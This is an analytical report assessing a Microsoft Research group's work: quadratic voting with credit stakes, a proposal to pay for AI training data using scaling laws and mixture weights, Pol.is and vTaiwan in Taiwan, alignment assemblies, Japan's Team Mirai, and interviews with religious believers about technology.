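There was a twist in the voting on changes. Each voter also staked one credit per vote and got two back if the result went their way. The aim was to reward members who reviewed changes carefully on behalf of busier ones. Suppose that *k* is 0.1 and a member thinks a change has an 80 percent chance of passing. Three votes in favour cost her 0.9 credits plus a stake of 3, and return 6 if she is right, for an average gain of 0.9. Three is also the most profitable number of votes. (The wiki's formula gives 1.5, which seems to be a slip.)

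A member earns credits for backing a popular change whether or not she likes it, and loses them for opposing it. She needs credits to have a say in later votes. The votes therefore mix what people want with what they expect others to want, although quadratic voting was supposed to measure what people want. The founders also started with a large advantage. The wiki expected Weyl and Tang to be among the largest holders of credits and the likely sponsors of the matching funds.

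It is hard to tell how well any of this worked, because neither the announcement nor the wiki gives the number of voters or the result of a single vote. The book's collaborators were not necessarily voters. *Plural Management* (South, Erichsen and colleagues, 2024), which Jain, Maymounkov and Weyl co-wrote, describes the system. It is dated January 2024, four months before the book came out, so it could not assess the finished experiment.

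### Data dignity and a price for training data

Lanier and Weyl argued for data dignity, including payment for people's data, in a 2018 essay in *Harvard Business Review*. They proposed organisations called "mediators of individual data", which would bargain on behalf of many people, much as unions do. These mediators would need to know roughly what their members' data was worth, but nobody had an efficient way to value one person's data.

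In 2026 Weyl and the computer scientist Raul Castro Fernandez offered an answer in *How AI Companies Can Pay Fair Rates for the Content They Need*. They concede that the valuation methods in the research literature are impractical, but argue that AI companies already have the two sets of numbers they need, because training a model produces both.

Scaling laws would set the total paid for data. These formulas, fitted to experiments, predict how much a model improves with more data or computing power. In standard economic theory, an input paid its marginal value receives a share of output equal to the percentage rise in output divided by the percentage rise in the input that caused it. So if 1 percent more data made a model 0.1 percent more valuable, data would earn 10 percent of the model's value.

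Each source's share of that total would then depend on the data mixture, which is the proportions in which a developer blends sources such as news, code and social media. If a company gives good journalism more weight than online comments, Weyl and Castro Fernandez take this as a sign of how much more the journalism is worth.

Suppose a model is worth $1 billion, 10 percent of that value is due to data, and one news archive makes up 5 percent of the training data. The data providers would receive $100 million in total, of which the archive would get $5 million. If data's share were 2 percent, the archive would get $1 million, and at 30 percent it would get $15 million.

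That sensitivity is a problem because nobody knows the true share. Scaling laws predict a model's error, but a small drop in error has no fixed dollar value. *The Economics of AI Training Data* (Oderinwale and Kazlauskas, 2026) describes this gap between technical and economic measures and lists data's contribution to production among the field's open problems.

### Do mixture weights measure value?

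Weyl and Castro Fernandez propose paying each source of data in proportion to its weight in the training mixture. In one special case, this pays for every word at the value of the last word from its source. *Explaining Data Mixing Scaling Laws* (2026) sets out the problem of finding the weights that give the lowest error on a chosen target, for a model of fixed size and a fixed amount of training text. At the best mixture, swapping a little text from one source for text from another cannot reduce the error, so the last word from each source is worth the same. If the developer pays that price for every word, each source's pay is proportional to its weight.

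The special case no longer holds when a source runs out. A developer might want far more expert medical writing than exists, so the last word of it is worth more than the last word of web text, and the weight understates its value. Close substitutes cause the opposite problem. If ten newspapers cover the same events, losing one does almost no harm even though losing all ten does a lot, so the weight on "news" doesn't determine how much each newspaper should be paid.

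Weights also depend on what the developer wants the model to do. In an experiment with four text sources, *Scaling Laws for Optimal Data Mixtures* (2025) found that the best training mixture always differed from the target mixture, except when the target was a single source. A company building a coding assistant would pay the same archive a different sum than a company building a model to write novels. That is reasonable in a market, but it means the weights reflect an archive's value to one buyer, not its general worth. Once payments depend on the weights, a company also has a reason to cut the weight of expensive sources, or to report them in broad categories that hide who supplied what.

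### Who would disclose the numbers, and who would get the money?

Companies would have to reveal their mixtures, or at least show them to an auditor, and they have little reason to do so voluntarily. Even the prices of existing deals are mostly secret. *A Sustainable AI Economy Needs Data Deals That Work for Generators* (Jia, Oala and colleagues, 2026) collected 73 publicly known deals, 57 of which disclosed no amount. Weyl and Castro Fernandez argue that companies would gain more from a steady supply of good data and legal certainty than they save by not paying. That may be true of the industry as a whole, but any one company would do better if its rivals paid and it did not. A law, a court settlement or a joint refusal by large publishers could change that. Brookings' *Same gatekeepers new tollbooths in the AI content licensing market* (2026) argues for policy intervention soon, because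 today's prices and deal structures will be hard to change once they become normal.

A formula for pricing sources would also not ensure that the money reaches the people who made them. Jia and colleagues report that Reddit had made $203 million from data licences by early 2024 and passed none of it to the volunteers who wrote the posts. They found only six deals that share revenue with creators. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas found that seven of 24 major deals included payments to creators. HarperCollins splits $5,000 per book equally with the author, and journalists at *Le Monde* get 25 percent because their union had the leverage to demand it.

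The legal scholar Matthew Sag doubts that such a market can work for training data. In *The False Hope of Content Licensing at Internet Scale* (2025), he argues that a single work adds almost nothing to a corpus of trillions of words, so deals make sense only with large rightsholders, and there are too few of those. The *New York Times* would need about 316,000 years to produce as much text as Meta used to train Llama 3. Sag also rejects collective licensing of the kind that songwriters use. Because nobody can reliably trace which works influenced an answer, the collecting body could not tie payments to use, and would in practice pay the big publishers and almost no one else.

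Weyl and Castro Fernandez's method answers the point about tracing. It bases payments on the training data, which the company knows, so nobody has to trace an answer back to its sources. Their focus on future supply also somewhat weakens the argument based on the 316,000 years, since a newspaper's next decade of reporting can be worth paying for even if it wouldn't fill a whole corpus.

Sag's point about small creators is harder to answer. If pages from across the web made up half the mixture in the $1 billion example, their owners would earn $50 million in total. With a billion pages, that is five cents a page, which is less than it would cost to find most of the owners. Mediators of the kind Lanier and Weyl imagined in 2018 could collect the money in bulk, but they would need another rule for dividing it, because the mixture gives a single weight to all the pages together.

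## What has come of its work with governments, political parties and faith communities?

Seven years before Microsoft set up the group, Taiwan was already using the tools that the group promotes. The best known is Pol.is, a consultation program that does not let people reply to one another's statements, which gives trolls little opportunity to disrupt the discussion.

### How Pol.is sorts votes into groups

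Gelauff (2026), in *It Takes Three to Converse*, analysed the votes from 119 Pol.is consultations, along with the software's code. A consultation runs like this:

1. The organiser writes some opening statements, typically about 23, and invites people to take part.
2. Each participant sees one statement at a time and chooses agree, disagree or pass. Participants can add statements of their own, which the organiser can reject.
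3. The software puts the votes in a grid, with a row for each person and a column for each statement. It then compresses the grid into a flat map (by principal component analysis), on which people who vote alike sit close together.
4. A clustering method divides the people on the map into between two and five groups.
5. To find common ground, the software multiplies each statement's rates of support in the different groups. A statement with 80 percent support in each of two groups scores 0.64. One with 100 percent in one group and 30 percent in the other scores only 0.30.

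The groups are less reliable than they look. The software always divides the public into at least two, even when most people agree. It also starts each new calculation from the last one, so the result can depend on the order in which votes arrived. When Gelauff recalculated the groups from the final votes alone, the number of groups changed in 42 of 112 consultations. He doesn't claim that his numbers are better, but he says organisers should do their own analysis before they announce that the public has split into, say, three camps.

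The software also affects which statements people see. Under its usual rule, a statement that ten people have all agreed with is 121 times as likely to come up next as one that ten people have all rejected, if the two are otherwise alike. An unpopular statement therefore gets fewer chances to find supporters. A bug switched the rule off from March 2025 to July 2026.

### The Uber case

vTaiwan, the consultation process that made Pol.is famous, came out of the Sunflower Movement of 2014, when protesters occupied Taiwan's parliament over a trade deal with China. The government then asked activists for a better way to communicate with young people, and the civic hackers of a community called g0v built one.

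Their best-known case concerned Uber, which had arrived in 2013 and was in conflict with taxi drivers. In the summer of 2015, g0v volunteers defined the topic and recruited Uber drivers, taxi companies and officials to vote on Pol.is. Bertelsmann Stiftung counts more than 4,500 participants and 145 statements, while Shareable's *Open-data Hactivists Help Taipei Craft Regulatory Response to Uber* puts participation at 3,000.

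Two groups soon formed, the one against Uber about twice as large as the one in favour. To win votes, members of each began writing statements that the other side could accept, for example about passenger safety and insurance. According to MIT Technology Review's *The simple but ingenious system Taiwan uses to crowdsource its laws* (2018), seven statements won almost universal approval. One proposed that drivers should be free to work for several fleets and platforms at once. On 27 August, the parties discussed the results at a live-streamed public meeting, and the government later adopted rules along similar lines. In a transcript on archive.tw, Tang credits the consultation with a new category of "e-taxi", which could charge more than the meter when demand was high but never less.

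The consultation did not end the conflict. By December 2016, Taiwan had fined Uber NT$66 million for 465 violations, and the cabinet wanted to raise the maximum fine from NT$150,000 to NT$25 million. Fortune (2016) reported that Uber called that decision "rushed" and "taken without consultation". In *Service Continues*, Uber complained that a later rule had also been made without drivers, car rental firms or platforms. Uber had an obvious interest in saying so, but the same statement shows that the consultation had left open whether Uber was a taxi company. The government wanted Uber to operate as a taxi dispatcher, and Uber refused to become a taxi company. Both sides could support one of the seven agreed statements, that the government should set up "a fair regulatory regime", without settling that question.

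### How much vTaiwan changed

By August 2018, vTaiwan had handled 26 cases, and its website claimed that 80 percent had led to "decisive government action", which does not necessarily mean a new law. In 2016, about 450 people used vTaiwan to break a four-year deadlock over selling alcohol online. They proposed credit-card payment and collection at convenience stores to keep children from buying alcohol, and within weeks the government had sent a draft bill to parliament. After a new president took office, her administration withdrew all pending bills and never reintroduced this one. A consultation on financial technology did lead to an act, which lets companies try out new services on a small scale.

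Officials from the relevant agencies had to take part in vTaiwan, according to the Computational Democracy Project, which maintains Pol.is. But the government did not have to accept the results. Jason Hsu, who helped create vTaiwan and later became an opposition legislator, called it "a tiger without teeth". The government used vTaiwan only for questions about the digital economy, although one of g0v's founders wanted to try it on pensions and labour law.

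Beth Noveck, who directed New York University's Governance Lab and had once praised vTaiwan, concluded that its early success did not last. In *Was vTaiwan such a big flop, after all?*, she quotes Hsu as saying that the government had not used it for any major decision since 2018. She probably overstates the early success. She writes that more than 200,000 people helped craft 26 pieces of national legislation, but the 26 were cases, at least one of which never became law. The 200,000 may not all have taken part, since People Powered's *vTaiwan’s hybrid approach to digital deliberation with AI* gives that number as the size of vTaiwan's mailing list in 2020.

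vTaiwan now has five to seven active volunteers and no direct government support. A typical event draws about 50 people, most of them well educated and between 20 and 40. The volunteers have no figures on how many policies they have shaped, but they report that Taiwan's human rights commission used some of their feedback in its advice on a draft AI law.

The volunteers have also found a risk in using AI to tidy up what people write. In a discussion of online fraud, a participant used a Mandarin word that can mean either an ordinary driver or someone who collects cash for fraudsters. A model replaced it with "basic labor of the fraud gangsters", which confused the other participants. The volunteers now insist that people review what the models produce.

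### Join and the alignment assemblies

In 2026, Weyl and colleagues wrote that Taiwan had scaled up vTaiwan and similar programmes until responding to citizens became "a standing government function". This describes vTaiwan poorly but is more accurate for Join, the government's own petition platform. By 2018, nearly five million of Taiwan's 23 million people were on Join. If a petition gets more than 5,000 signatures and an agency agrees to take part, the agency must explain point by point why it accepts or rejects the proposal. Taiwan also placed specially trained civil servants in its ministries to keep citizens involved while officials design and carry out policy.

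One Join petition proposed caning people for drunk driving, sexual assault and child abuse. More than 10,000 people voted, at first splitting into supporters, opponents and a third group who thought caning too mild. The statements all three groups supported were about prevention, and officials went on to consider alcohol locks for cars. The result was useful but left the petitioners' question about punishment unanswered.

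In May 2023, Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs joined the Collective Intelligence Project in holding "alignment assemblies", where the public discusses how AI should develop, according to its *Alignment Assemblies*. The largest documented assembly, on 23 March 2024, discussed how big platforms should use AI against false information. The ministry sent 200,000 text messages to random numbers, received 1,760 valid replies and chose participants to match the population by sex, age and region. In all, 447 people met online in 44 small groups. Because fewer than 1% of those invited replied, the participants may have cared more about the subject than most people do. The assembly did not test Pol.is, because it used Stanford University's deliberation software, according to the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Taiwan Deliberation on Utilizing AI to Enhance Information Integrity*.

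Afterwards, 85.3 percent said that large platforms should bear the main responsibility for the integrity of information, and 85.5 percent supported heavy fines for misusing AI, according to ministry figures quoted on a Japanese Scrapbox wiki page, *2024/3台湾の熟義でプラットフォームに責任を求める声は減少している*. Most participants already held these views before the discussion, and support fell during it by 3.2 and 4.4 percentage points respectively.

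It is harder to say what the government adopted as a result. *「Utilizing AI to Enhance Information Integrity」Citizens’ Deliberative Assembly*, from Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs, says the event will "correspond to" an anti-fraud bill requiring platforms to label deepfakes in advertisements, but the cabinet had already proposed that bill. The assembly may have made it easier for parliament to pass the bill in July 2024, but nothing in the ministry's account shows that it changed the text. In a transcript on archive.tw, Tang now describes the assembly as a response to scam advertisements, which makes the law look more like its direct product than the assembly's four broader questions suggest. vTaiwan's volunteers later held an event on the act because they thought legislators had neglected its risks to human rights.

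### California, Japan and the group's own part

The later cases have less evidence. Microsoft Research lists Engaged California, a state programme for public deliberation, and a German project called Deutschland Wie Geht's, but gives no participation figures or results for either.

Japan's Team Mirai has at least competed in elections. Takahiro Anno, a science fiction writer and AI engineer, founded the party and won a seat in the upper house in 2025, when the party took more than two percent of the national vote, as Tang recounts on archive.tw (2025). The party has since grown. Microsoft Research now says it has "seats" in the national legislature but doesn't give the number, and in July 2026 Weyl and colleagues called it the country's fastest-growing party.

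Team Mirai practises what its supporters call broad listening. People can send in their views at any time, AI helps to sort and discuss them, and the party turns them into policy proposals. Dashboards show politicians where opinion divides and where it overlaps. This gives far more detail than an election, but only about people who choose to contribute, and the party still decides how to respond. Its votes show that the idea or Anno is popular, but not that the party represents its voters better than its rivals do.

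The group's own part in all this is mostly small or undocumented:

| Case | Who runs it | Known link to the group |
|---|---|---|
| vTaiwan | Volunteers, formerly with government support | The group's model; began years before the group |
| Join | Taiwan's government | Also older than the group |
| Alignment assemblies | Taiwan's digital ministry | The Collective Intelligence Project is a partner of the group, and Siddarth has belonged to both |
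| Engaged California | The state of California | Microsoft Research says it "studies and supports" such projects |
| Team Mirai | A political party | Anno read *Plurality* before he decided to run |

In November 2025, Microsoft Research said that the group was giving "on-going design input" to governments and parties and taking part in experiments and evaluations. It did not say which projects received the input or what changed as a result, so this could mean a great deal of work or a few conversations. The book is the group's clearest influence on Team Mirai. Its influence on the alignment assemblies comes through people and partner organisations, and the ministry's overview does not mention Microsoft.

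### Why religion?

The group's role is much clearer in Technology for Religious Empowerment, which it presented in November 2025 as its latest project. The case for it is that about 76 percent of people identify with a religion and congregations are among the oldest self-governing communities, yet researchers who study how people use computers have mostly ignored them.

The group also has a commercial motive. In *Technology for Religious Empowerment*, it calls the work "a business imperative" and plans to involve the Microsoft teams that serve religious non-profits. It has helped run a hackathon for such organisations and supported the launch of the Vatican's Builders AI forum. The two motives can conflict, because a congregation might be better off with less technology, which Microsoft has little reason to recommend.

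### The interviews with believers

*Good Faith Design* (Lutz, Olsen and colleagues, 2025) reports the project's first study. Nina Lutz, a doctoral student and intern at Microsoft, interviewed 48 people from 11 faiths for an average of nearly two hours each. They included imams, rabbis, priests, scholars, policy analysts and three venture capital investors. Lutz found 20 by cold email and six through her academic contacts. The other 22 came from professional and faith groups that the team already had access to, mostly through her supervisors.

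The interviewees did not see technology companies as neutral. Seventeen called the companies' commitments "dogmatic", especially the belief that more technology is always better. But four religious scholars said religious institutions had abused power in similar ways. Many interviewees remembered the early internet fondly for searchable scriptures and contact with scattered members. They thought it went wrong around 2010, when algorithms began to choose what people saw. A Lutheran pastor said, "No one wants politics in church, but the algorithm sure does."

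Many were happy to let software handle schedules or background research, but not write a prayer or a sermon. They worried about AI companions, and 31 of the 48 brought up idolatry, the worship of something in place of God. People from Eastern traditions were often more relaxed. A Buddhist monk had customised AI tools to help him meditate, and a family that looks after a Shinto shrine said projected images had brought young people back.

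The most practical finding is that a safety test designed around Western ideas of indecency would miss some harms. A Muslim activist said that an AI image showing her without a hijab would be traumatic, but the companies test mainly for nudity.

From the interviews, Lutz and colleagues drew six values for designers:

- **Wonder:** leave room for uncertainty. A system might decline to answer some questions and send the user to other people instead.
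- **Humility:** be open about what a product cannot do.
- **Space:** protect time for rest and reflection, as the Sabbath does.
- **Embodiedness:** accept that some experiences need a body and a place. Virtual reality might be better used to explore ruined temples than to imitate weekly worship.
- **Community:** judge a product by whether it strengthens relationships, not by how much attention it holds.
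- **Eternity:** plan for the long term, including what happens to a device when people throw it away.

These are sensible, but a designer could agree with all six and still not know what to build. The interviewees also didn't try a product based on them, so the study cannot show that such a product would serve believers better.

The study also cannot show how common any of these views are. The sample leans towards Christians and Americans, has few Hindus, and includes many people who work on religion and technology. All the interviews were in English. Lutz and colleagues acknowledge these limits, and add that their team has generally positive views of religion and includes no atheists. The study can still find problems that nobody had thought to test for, like the one with the hijab.

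The interviewees doubted that their comments would lead companies to act. They feared that religion would become another superficial corporate promise, and most put more hope in regulation.

In a second project, the group ran a red-teaming workshop for faith leaders in the Seattle area, who often deal with people in crisis. Red-teaming means trying to make an AI model behave badly so that its developer can fix the fault. The group reports that the leaders found new vulnerabilities, but it gave no examples and didn't say how many leaders took part, so the claim can't be assessed. It was still preparing the results for publication when it announced the finding.

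### Who speaks for a faith?

Clergy and scholars are easy to find and interview, but they are not typical believers, and they may have reasons to present their community as more united than it is. Microsoft Research's *Technology for Religious Empowerment* promises that the group will consult a "diverse and representative" set of religious people and support larger surveys. It does not explain who would count as representative when, for example, a bishop and most of his parishioners disagree about contraception.

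The problem becomes more serious when software has to state what a faith teaches. *FaithfulBench* (2026) tests whether AI advice upholds or undermines the user's religion. The researchers are outside the group but thank Weyl for discussions. They used language models to draft a standard for each tradition from its canonical sources, and had people versed in the tradition review it. This is a reasonable way to catch errors of doctrine, but a believer who disagrees with the official teaching may want advice that would score poorly against such a standard.

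Strengthening a community can also strengthen its hold on members who want to dissent or leave. Lutz and colleagues recognise this danger, writing that nearly all major religions have caused serious harm, including violence and the exclusion of marginalised people. Some of their interviewees also feared that certain faiths would gain too much influence over technology. Lutz and colleagues respond that religion should be one perspective among several, never a superior one, and that everyone should be free to practise or not.

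Communal alignment offers a partial remedy because it would show where a user's communities disagree. A gay teenager in a conservative church could see what his other communities think. But this works only if the software knows about those communities, and he may have good reason to hide them, especially if his parents or his church run the account. The Collaboratory has not yet said how its tools would protect him.
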